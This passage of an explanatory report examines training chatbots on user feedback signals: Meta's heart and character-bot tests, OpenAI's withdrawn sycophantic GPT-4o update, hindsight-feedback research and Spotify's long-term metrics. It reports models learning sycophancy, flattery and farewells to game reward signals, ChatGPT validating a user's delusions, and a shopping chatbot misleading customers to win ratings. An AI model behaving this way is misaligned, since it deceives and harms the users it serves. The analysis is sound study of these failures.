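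But Meta assigned users to versions, not prompts, so a few enthusiasts who happen to land in one group can supply many of its hearts. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give the correction for the simplest case, in which every user contributes *m* messages and any two messages from the same user have a correlation of ρ. The variance is then larger than the independent calculation assumes by a factor of

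$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

The team's test statistics, which give each difference in standard errors, were 2.12 for the moderate model and 5.87 for the aggressive one. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if its statistic exceeds 1.96. The moderate result is therefore no longer significant if the true variance is at least (2.12/1.96)², or 1.17, times the assumed variance. The aggressive result remains significant until the true variance is about 9 times the assumed variance.

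| Messages per user | Correlation that cancels the moderate result | Correlation that cancels the aggressive result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | None |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

People differ widely in how readily they tap a heart, so a correlation of 0.02 is plausible but one of 0.89 is not. With 20 messages per user and a correlation of 0.1, the moderate model's *p* value rises from 0.034 to about 0.21, while the aggressive model's stays below 0.001. The aggressive model therefore almost certainly raised the rate of hearts per message, but the moderate model, which the team considered the better balance, may not have.

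Deng and colleagues add that the simple formula is rarely realistic, because some users write far more than others. They recommend the delta method, which computes the variance from two totals for each user, here the number of hearts and the number of messages. It needs no data beyond the ordinary logs.

A common mistake in both planning and analysing tests is to ignore the similarity between observations from the same user. Zhou and colleagues at Apple simulated users with an average of five sessions each and chose the sample size as if sessions were independent. When they kept the usual number of sessions per user, the test found a false difference 11.4% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. They also describe a real test that would have run for a week on a tenth of the traffic under the standard formula, but needed four weeks after correction.

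### The character chatbots

Nie and colleagues avoided this mistake by calculating uncertainty from totals for each user. They also had a different goal, which was to increase engagement with Meta's AI characters, which people talk to for entertainment and company. The team built 15 versions of the model between January 2024 and April 2025. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta tested each of the other eight on live users for seven days.

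The team measured success by engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the average share of days in the week on which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all.

Depth can mislead by itself because it leaves out people who stop using the product. Suppose 50 users send 2 messages a week and another 50 send 20, an average of 11. If a new version drives away half of the light users and changes nothing else, the average rises to 14, an apparent improvement of 27%. Breadth would fall, so the team was right to report both.

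Its main reward model was trained on comparisons by paid annotators, who chose the more engaging response. Even this model, after training on one batch of annotators' live chats, was right only about 50–55% of the time on later batches, where guessing would give 50%. The team therefore kept adding new comparisons as it released new versions.

The team also trained classifiers on five user signals: whether the user continued, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written comments. It kept only the classifiers for continuing and thumbs-up, which had performed most consistently. In a small study, both ranked the versions in broadly the same order as the annotators' reward model, and their scores rose from version 7 to version 12. Version 12 later failed, which the two classifiers apparently did not predict.

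### Four biases in the signals

The team decided that these classifiers were unsuitable as direct rewards because users' marks had four biases.

| Bias | What happens in the data | What a classifier can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after the final answer | To prefer long answers to questions |
| Praise at the end | Users press thumbs-up around the time of thanks and farewells | To prefer flattery and farewells |
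| Uneven label ratios | Some types of conversation attract far more positive marks than others | To recognise the type of conversation |
| Earlier turns | A pleasant conversation earns its last response a good mark | To score the mood of earlier messages |

Delayed feedback and praise at the end are the most dangerous of these in training because they favor long answers and farewells over other responses to the same prompt, and a policy can easily ask fewer questions and say more goodbyes. The type of conversation and the mood of earlier messages are the same for every response to a given prompt, so much of their direct effect cancels.

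The heart-trained versions of Meta AI showed both biases, asking about half as many follow-up questions and saying "bye" roughly three to four times as often. This result came from a different product and mostly from a different button, which makes it more likely that the biases are general.

Earlier messages can also cause problems that correcting the reward model doesn't fix. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so adding them couldn't directly raise the policy's reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes this to language models' tendency to imitate the style of the conversation so far, which training can amplify. The same tendency may also partly explain why Meta AI kept saying goodbye after it had done so once. The team therefore began to clean the conversations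 it used as training prompts.

A related problem affected the choice of prompts. The team wanted to train on difficult prompts, so it first looked for those whose responses had low average scores. But scores from its preference reward models are not comparable between prompts, and long conversations tended to score lower. This method selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, so the team switched to prompts whose responses varied widely in score.

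### Version 12 and the ceiling on win rates

Before each release, the team used its reward model to compare the new version's responses with the previous version's. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the new response scores higher. The team calculated it separately for internal conversations, mostly with staff and contractors, and for conversations with real users. These are the results for the eight public versions:

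| Version | Win rate, internal | Win rate, users | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

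Version 12 had the highest win rate on user conversations and the largest drop in depth, though the drop was barely significant (confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%). Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had moved into a region where the reward model was unreliable, as happens past the peak of an over-optimisation curve. From then on, they aimed for a win rate of about 60%, with a ceiling of 65%.

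The team's own results give little support for the 65% limit. Versions 11 and 14 had the two largest gains in breadth, but both exceeded 65% on user conversations, so a strict limit would have blocked them. The team says versions 13 to 15 kept to the new limits, although version 14 reached 68.1%, and elsewhere the paper gives the limit as 70%.

A win rate is also a poor measure of how far a policy has moved. If a developer takes two responses from the old model and keeps the one that scores higher, that response will beat a third from the same model two times out of three. This is a win rate of 66.7%, though every response comes from the old model. A policy that has learned to write something strange that the reward model overrates could have the same win rate.

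A large gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign. In version 12, the rate was 27 points higher on user conversations than on internal ones. The next largest gap was 11 points, in version 14, and no other gap exceeded 6. Version 12's internal rate was also only 43.7%, so the reward model usually scored the old version higher in those conversations. The team now also treats a large gap as a danger sign, but it has seen only one clear failure, which is too few to set a precise threshold.

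Version 12 also shows how suddenly a proxy can stop working. Across the other seven versions, the win rate on user conversations correlated with the change in breadth at about 0.85. Including version 12 lowers the correlation to 0.50. These figures are rough because there are so few versions, but a developer who had seen only the first four public releases would have had good reason to expect version 12 to do well.

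Version 12's failure is weaker evidence against user signals than it may seem. The 70.7% came from the reward model trained on annotators' choices, not from a classifier of hearts or thumbs. Nie and colleagues describe their reward as a combination of that model and the user-signal classifiers, but don't specify what version 12's reward contained. They cite both its failure and the four biases as reasons for removing user signals from direct training. The biases are a good reason, but version 12 mainly shows that a reward model trained on paid comparisons can be over-optimised too.

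It is also unclear which features of version 12 people disliked. The team mentions excessive emojis, but its results table shows emojis in 16.7% of version 12's responses, compared with 20.2% for version 10, which did well. The comment and the table may refer to different sets of prompts.

### What counted as success

All of these results concern engagement over seven days. Breadth is fairly close to short-term retention, because it records whether people came back during the week, while depth is closer to time spent. With version 13, active users did about a fifth more with their characters, but the share of days on which people were active rose by only 2%. Users may have enjoyed the conversations more or found them harder to stop. The two measures can't distinguish between these possibilities, and the team did not ask users which it was.

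The tests also don't show whether the gains lasted. If the effects measured in every week-long test had persisted, breadth at version 15 would have been about 21% higher than before version 8, and depth about 74% higher. The team doesn't report directly comparing the last version with the one it launched with. It says that engagement grew over the period, but that the models were not the only cause.

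Some of the gains also came from new features rather than better rewards. Version 9 let users ask for images, and this feature alone raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as the whole version did. Version 10 began adding images unprompted, which the team considers the main reason for its gain.

Quality improved in ways that don't depend on engagement. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Annotators had been marking and rewriting such responses, so this improvement came more from paid labels than from user behavior.

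### Where the two teams disagree

The two teams reached almost opposite conclusions. Han and colleagues chose the heart, and by their criteria the signal "user continues" is too ambiguous. Nie and colleagues tried the heart, dropped it and kept "user continues". Differences between the products explain much of the disagreement, because continuing a conversation is better evidence of enjoyment with an invented character than with an assistant.

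The teams also judged success differently. The first team trained on hearts and then counted hearts, so a model that pleased people only as they left would still look like an improvement. The character team judged every version by whether people returned and how much they wrote, which none of its classifiers predicted directly. These measures showed that version 12 had failed, though it would have looked like the team's greatest success if judged by the reward model's scores on user conversations.

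The two teams disagree less about method than they seem to. Han and colleagues used hearts as a direct reward, but they did so by generating four responses, selecting one by its score and updating the model on it. Nie and colleagues used user signals only to help rank candidate responses for the training set. The main difference is what else influenced the selection. On the prompts set aside for hearts, Han and colleagues used the heart classifier as the only reward. Nie and colleagues used thumbs-up and "continues" scores alongside a reward model trained on annotators' choices. Han and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for the future, in which a response can earn credit for hearts only if it also scores well on helpfulness.

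Both teams found that people tend to give feedback as a conversation ends, and that a model trained on that feedback can learn to imitate endings. A developer can check for this before training. The character team routinely compares how often phrases and styles occur in the responses its data favours and in the others. The same comparison on the Meta AI data would have shown that responses containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive a heart.

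## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Meta's researchers noticed their assistant's needless farewells while comparing experimental models. OpenAI discovered a more serious fault only after it had released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, to all its users. The company had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two post-mortems, gives the sequence of events:

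| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night changed its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune that users were complaining on social media by the weekend. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of their examples. ChatGPT praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick". When a user claimed they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

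Most people saw something milder. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for feedback on an outline and being told her material was "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". She enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. A thumbs-up button would have recorded her enjoyment but not her later doubt.

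### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of both user feedback and ChatGPT's memory of a user. To make better use of feedback, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when they were combined. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. In the post-mortem, OpenAI doesn't explain what the primary reward measures or how much weight the new one had.

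An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Under the training objective with a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is its total reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one, and starts out equally likely to give either. The honest answer's reward is 0.2 higher, β is 0.04, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.08 towards flattery:

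| Changes included | Honest answer's lead in reward | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.7% |
| One | 0.12 | 4.7% |
| Two | 0.04 | 27% |
| Three | −0.04 | 73% |

A developer who tested each change separately would never see more than 5% flattery, and might accept that in exchange for other improvements. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before launch, but the evaluation included no test for sycophancy.

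Some of the flattery may have come from the system prompt instead of the training. Goldman reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt, which told the model to "match the user's vibe" before the rollback and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" afterward. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, also said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's longer post-mortem mentions the prompt only as part of the fix.

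### What OpenAI knew before the release

The update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts for skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two responses shown side by side, and usage patterns.

Experienced staff at the company also talk to each new model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them thought this one "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged". Its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, already ruled out sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. None of that work had become part of the release process,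 and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to act on favourable numbers or on a few people's unease. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

According to *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a later New York Times investigation, a version labelled "HH" won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. Daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it anyway.

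This account differs from OpenAI's on whether the testers called the model sycophantic or only had a vague feeling that something was off. If they did call it sycophantic, the company had the correct diagnosis before launch and gave more weight to return visits.

### Why two favourable measures were little better than one

Cheng and colleagues found that flattery can raise both users' ratings and their wish to return. Thumbs-ups and return visits may therefore not be separate pieces of evidence, even though a thumbs-up is a judgement of one answer and a return visit is a decision to use the product again.

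Suppose half of a company's candidate updates are improvements, and each measure favours 80% of the improvements and 30% of the other updates. If one measure favours an update, the chance that it is an improvement is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. If both favour it and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 88%. If their errors are the same, the second measure adds no information and the chance stays at 73%.

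Now suppose the expert testers object. They object to 20% of improvements and 60% of other updates, and their mistakes are unrelated to those of the two measures:

| How the company treats the two measures | Chance of an improvement before the objection | After the objection |
|---|---|---|
| As independent evidence | 88% | 70% |
| As one piece of evidence | 73% | 47% |

The first calculation favours launching and the second narrowly favours waiting. Thumbs ratings and return visits share only some of their errors, so the right answer would lie between the two. OpenAI hasn't published the data needed to estimate the overlap, but the testers' objection still deserved more weight than a count of two measures against one would give it, because the testers could dislike a model that users enjoyed.

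The thumbs ratings in the A/B test were also weak evidence by themselves, because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them.

It is less clear that a longer A/B test would have exposed the problem. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so nobody learned whether it would eventually have driven people away. Goldman's reaction suggests that some users would have lost trust in it. Other users became very attached to other versions of GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. Some of them complained that its successor's guardrails discouraged the relationships they had formed. Return visits from these users would have counted in the model's favour however long the test ran.

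### Whether the signal or its weight was at fault

OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. On this view, the company's two mistakes were letting the new reward weaken the primary one and releasing the update without measuring sycophancy, and neither had much to do with the signal itself.

Events before and after the update give this view some support. The Decoder notes that the March version, to which OpenAI reverted, also had sycophancy problems, so the thumbs reward added in April can't have been the only cause. OpenAI later reduced sycophancy by adding a reward aimed directly at reducing it, which suggests that a suitable counterweight can work.

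But user signals could still have contributed to the problems in March, because OpenAI was using them in other ways too. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first post-mortem, describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of training its models and says that this update "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025, traces much of GPT-4o's popularity to another user signal. ChatGPT showed people two responses side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Pre-release versions trained heavily on user signals had hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, so people must have preferred them largely for other qualities.

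Giving the signal a lower weight would also have left its bias in place. If a primary reward has to limit sycophancy, something else in the training must be encouraging it, and sycophancy can return if a later change weakens that reward. Even a small weight can change behaviour, as the farewells from Meta's moderate heart model showed.

OpenAI could settle the question by training the same model with and without the thumbs reward and counting the sycophantic answers from each, but it has not described such a comparison. The missing sycophancy evaluation better explains why the company released the model. The model probably became sycophantic because of both a biased signal and a poorly chosen weight.

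### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In the first post-mortem, OpenAI promised to revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In the second, it committed to treating behaviour problems, including personality problems, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

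The sycophancy tests appeared in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company graded responses in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. It considered this more effective than adjusting the system prompt. These are the results for GPT-5's fast model, gpt-5-main, and its slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking:

| Model | Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | Change in live sycophancy compared with GPT-4o |
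|---|---|---|
| Latest GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paying users |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | – |

The live figures come from early A/B tests, in which OpenAI graded a random sample of responses. OpenAI had lacked this kind of evidence in April. However, a model trained on a sycophancy score may learn to satisfy the grader instead of becoming more honest. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had raised this concern with Goldman in the spring, saying that a developer who tells a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

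OpenAI later extended its tests to related harms. In October 2025, it added evaluations of mental health and emotional reliance after working with more than 170 mental health experts. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, it added simulated long conversations, which can reveal problems that a single response doesn't.

There is much less public evidence on whether OpenAI kept its promise about long-term satisfaction. In its August 2025 post on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback", but it didn't describe the change or say how much weight long-term satisfaction now had. A few days earlier, Georgetown Law had pointed out that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone else to verify them. Return visits also remained a commercial goal. According to The Decoder, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over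 competition that October, and the company aimed to increase daily users by 5% by year-end. It also made ChatGPT's tone warmer again because users missed GPT-4o's.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the models that became ChatGPT's defaults that August, gives some idea of how the company now handles conflicting evidence. The contents page has no heading for sycophancy, though the report covers emotional reliance. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of messages from the new GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's safety policies, a statistically significant increase from 3.3% for the previous default model. OpenAI launched the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments, and said it would investigate the disparity.

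As in April 2025, OpenAI let a good online result outweigh a warning from another test. The online evidence was more relevant this time because it concerned undesirable responses rather than how much users liked the model. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ChatGPT's traffic, so an experiment needs very many users to detect even a threefold increase in bad responses. OpenAI gives no numbers for the online result, so outsiders can't tell whether it was strong enough to outweigh the warning.

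### What A/B tests select for

A company that never trained on user signals could still end up with a sycophantic chatbot if it released only the versions that brought people back. A new version can bring people back by being more useful, but also by agreeing with them, encouraging them to get attached, or bluffing when it doesn't know an answer so that they don't try a competitor. An A/B test that counts return visits doesn't distinguish between these causes.

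Suppose each candidate version changes return visits by *h* + *s*, where *h* is the effect of real help and *s* the effect of everything else that makes a chatbot hard to leave, or its stickiness. Both effects vary independently around zero, with standard deviations σ_h and σ_s, and the company releases every candidate for which the sum is positive. The average gain in help per release is then

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid h+s>0]=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_s^2}}$$

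and the gain in stickiness is the same with σ_s² on top. The two gains are therefore in proportion to the variances. Helping people more is usually harder than pleasing them more, so let σ_h be 0.5 and σ_s be 1. Each release then adds 0.18 units of help and 0.71 units of stickiness on average. After 25 releases the chatbot has gained 4.5 units of help and 17.8 of stickiness, although nobody set out to make it sticky. If each unit of stickiness does a quarter of a unit of harm, users are no better off than at the start.

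Real updates are less random than this because engineers design most of them to help, which raises the average of *h*. Companies also make few major releases. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A/B tests therefore exert much weaker pressure than training does. According to OpenAI, the sycophancy of April 2025 came mainly from training. The A/B test failed to stop it.

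The argument also depends on what OpenAI measures in its tests. Its test of GPT-5 was an A/B test too, but it included a direct measure of sycophancy. If OpenAI had graded a sample of HH's responses in the same way, the experiment that favoured HH might have given it a reason to withhold the model.

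## Training on later judgements and limiting the pull of a proxy

ChatGPT's users rated the April 2025 update before they could know whether its encouragement was any good. A developer can instead reward the model for something closer to the long-term outcome, such as a judgement people make after seeing the consequences. Or it can keep the early signal and limit how much training on it changes the model.

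### Rating advice after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that someone who rates advice immediately is partly rating a prediction of how it will turn out. A shopper likes a chatbot's recommendation because she expects the television to have 8K resolution, and the chatbot can raise that expectation just by saying it does. If she rates the chatbot after unpacking the television, a false claim no longer earns a good rating.

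Real consequences take time, and it is hard to justify giving people bad advice just to collect their ratings. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences:

1. The chatbot works for a shop that sells three versions of a product. It knows the price and eight features of each, but the customer can't see the features.
2. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays a customer who needs one particular feature. It talks to the chatbot and then buys one of the products or nothing.
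3. The same large model simulates what happens next, and the customer learns whether the purchase has the feature.
4. The customer compares this experience with one at a second shop and picks the better service.

The choices form 10,000 preference pairs for each task. The team trained small Llama models on these pairs, and trained comparison models on choices the simulated customer made without step 3.

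To measure how well a chatbot served the customer, the team gave a purchase without the required feature a utility of −1 and no purchase a utility of 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. These are the results for Llama-2-7B after reinforcement learning:

| Feedback used in training | Average rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
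|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After consequences simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After consequences simulated by Llama-2-7B itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The model trained on immediate feedback got nearly perfect ratings, but its customers would have done better to buy nothing.

The team then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who each went through one of ten shopping scenarios:

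| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers could return the product) | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that counted immediate ratings would have found no difference between these models, even though their later ratings differed greatly. But the participants read answers that the models had written in advance, so the study covers only ten situations. The participants also only evaluated the models, and all the training labels came from simulated customers.

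In a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. This is encouraging but imprecise, because ten matches out of ten would still happen about 5% of the time if the true rate of agreement were only 74%.

### What the simulator has to know

The method depends on keeping the simulated outcome independent of what the chatbot said. The developer can do this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The chatbot then gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is, even if the simulator makes mistakes.

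The chatbot can still learn to recommend actions whose results the simulator overestimates. In the case of the woman who quarrelled with her sister, a simulator that predicts blunt confrontations will end well would reward the chatbot for recommending one. In the shop example, the relevant fact was in a table of product features, but no such table exists for family quarrels.

Hindsight feedback also misses problems the customer never discovers. Liang and colleagues report a failure case in which a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot presents the $950 one as the only option. The customer buys it, finds that the racks adjust, and has no reason to complain. The team also tried "oracle hindsight", which reveals all the relevant information, but real users rarely get that much.

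Another question is how far ahead the simulation has to look. If each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before, *N* steps of hindsight can miss up to a share

$$\gamma^{N+1}$$

of the largest possible difference in value between two pieces of advice. With γ = 0.9, thirty steps miss at most 4%. With γ = 0.99, which suits advice that matters for months if a step is a day, they can miss 73%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex situations will need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

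### Predicting a late outcome from early evidence

Recommender systems have gone further in using real long-term outcomes. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe how Spotify changed its podcast recommendations. The company had been recommending the show a listener was most likely to try. But people often try one show and form a habit around another, so the new system multiplies two predictions:

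$$\text{score} = P(\text{tries the show}) \times (1 + \text{expected days of return})$$

The second prediction covers about 60 days and is based on earlier listeners with similar tastes. Suppose 10% of people would try a comedy show and 6% would try a history show. Those who try the comedy show would return on one more day, and those who try the history show would return on nine. Counting the first day, the comedy show scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and the history show scores 0.06 × 10 = 0.6, so Spotify would recommend the history show.

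In an A/B test of a single recommendation, the new method reduced the number of people who tried the recommended show. But among users for whom the methods could pick different shows, listening to the recommended show over 60 days rose by 81%. A second test changed one row of recommendations for nine weeks and raised total podcast listening in the app by 1.7% in the eighth week. The 1.7% figure is a better measure of the change's value to Spotify because it accounts for people who would otherwise have listened to something else.

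Maystre and colleagues credit much of this success to measuring returns to the recommended show instead of activity in the whole app. They say that one recommendation's effect on months of app use is hard to detect, like one unhealthy meal's effect on lifetime health. In their offline experiments, the narrower measure and the split into two predictions cut the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000.

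This system had to wait 60 days to learn whether a new show was habit-forming. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to shorten the wait, and an extended version (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) reports how it performed at Spotify. The method learns from older shows how early listening relates to later listening. It then predicts a new show's 60-day total from its listening so far, and updates the prediction every day.

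A simplified example shows the calculation. Across past shows, let the share of listeners who return the next day average 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and let the 60-day total average 8 days, with a standard deviation of 3. The two have a correlation of 0.8. A new show has 100 listeners, and 30% of them return the next day. With so few listeners, the sampling error is about 4 points, so the method gives the new figure a weight of 5²/(5² + 4²), or 0.61, and estimates the true share at 26.1%. The predicted 60-day total is

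$$8 + 0.8 \times \tfrac{3}{5} \times 6.1 \approx 10.9 \text{ days}$$

With 10,000 listeners the prediction would be 12.8 days. But even with unlimited listeners its standard deviation would be 1.8 days, because the first return doesn't fully determine the habit. Observing later days reduces this uncertainty.

In simulations based on 8.77 million real listening histories, this approach did almost as well as an impossible one that had every 60-day result immediately. A method that used only next-day returns did much worse. The advantage depended on the older shows. When Zhang and colleagues replaced what the method had learned from them with uninformative assumptions, it did no better than waiting 60 days for the full results.

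Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test involving hundreds of millions of users. For recently released shows, listening per recommendation seen rose by over 50%, measured over the following 60 days. Across all shows, it rose by over 10%, but slightly fewer people tried something new. Spotify now uses the method in production.

### Rewarding behaviour that precedes a habit

An easier approach is to find medium-term behaviour that predicts the outcome and add it to the existing reward. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, studied two million occasional users of a recommendation platform with billions of users. Only 2.3% became frequent users within five months, too rare an event to train on directly. The team looked for early behaviour that distinguished these people from the rest and chose two measures, how varied the topics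 they consumed were and how soon they returned to the home page.

The team then changed the reward for each item a user consumed. For variety, the new reward was

$$R = R_0 \, e^{5\,(D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}})}$$

Here *R*₀ is the original reward and *D* measures the variety in the user's last two weeks of activity. If an item raises or lowers *D* by 0.02, its reward rises or falls by about 10% from *R*₀. An item that people ignore gets no reward, however much variety it would have added. For return visits, the team multiplied the reward by 11 if the user came back to the home page soon enough and found something worth consuming.

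In live experiments, both changes raised measures of how often people visited. The effect of variety grew during the test, which suggests that it was more than novelty. These experiments are more convincing than the logs that led to the two measures, where behaviour patterns predicted who would become a frequent user only slightly better than chance among users with similar early activity (AUROC between 0.57 and 0.63). The result for home-page returns is somewhat expected, because the team was rewarding early visits. Neither experiment shows that people were glad to have visited more.

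### What a chatbot would need

Spotify's methods rely on thousands of people discovering the same show. A chatbot seldom gives the same response twice, so a developer would have to group responses by a recurring feature, such as whether the chatbot asks a clarifying question before giving legal advice. The developer could randomly vary whether the chatbot asks one, follow each user's case and learn which approach works better.

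The outcome would also have to concern the task, not the whole product. For code, it might be whether the code is still in the user's project after 60 days. For advice, it might be how the user, asked a month later, says things turned out. Counting returns to the same topic as a sign of satisfaction would be a mistake. A listener who keeps returning to a podcast probably enjoys it, but someone who keeps returning to the same tax question may never have got a proper answer.

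A developer that collects such answers could use the Spotify approach to avoid waiting a month for each one. It would learn from completed cases how early evidence, such as complaints and repeated questions, relates to the later answer, and then predict that answer for recent cases. Spotify can learn from old podcasts because new ones resemble them, but for a chatbot these relationships may change with every new model. For example, a more flattering model may get fewer early complaints about equally bad advice.

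Recent proposals have not solved this problem. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training should account for effects on cognitive capacity, relationships, emotional well-being, and agency and identity. *Position* (2026), which calls for optimising language models for well-being, notes that such outcomes are rarely available and hard to turn into frequent training signals.

Other recent work uses simulation. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) projects the long-term consequences of a model's answers and uses them to refine its reward. On safety benchmarks, the resulting models won over 70% of comparisons with the strongest alternative. *UserRL* (2025) trains models in eight environments with simulated users and finds that scoring whole conversations works better than dividing credit finely between turns. Some of the improvement carried over to real users. The scoring result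 suggests that a developer who measures an outcome late may not need to work out which response led to it, though these conversations covered far less than a month of someone's life.

### Smaller weights and constraints

Until late outcomes are available, a developer may have to train on early signals and limit the harm they cause. The simplest way is to give each signal a small weight, as Meta did with hearts, but this doesn't remove the signal's bias.

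A weight is also hard to set because its effect depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose training can make a chatbot warmer by an amount *x*, which raises its heart score by *x* and lowers its helpfulness score from 1.5 to 1.5 − *x*². With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.28 on hearts, the weighted total is highest at *x* = 0.2, where helpfulness has fallen by 0.04. If the next heart classifier's scores are spread twice as widely, the same weights give *x* = 0.4, and the drop in helpfulness quadruples to 0.16.

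A constraint avoids this. The developer decides how much helpfulness it is willing to lose and maximises the signal within that limit:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[\text{signal}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{helpfulness}] \ge h_0$$

In practice, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{signal}] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{helpfulness}] - h_0\big)$$

and adjusts λ as it goes. When helpfulness drops below *h*₀, λ rises and helpfulness counts for more. When there is room to spare, λ falls. With *h*₀ = 1.46, the example settles at *x* = 0.2 whichever classifier the developer uses.

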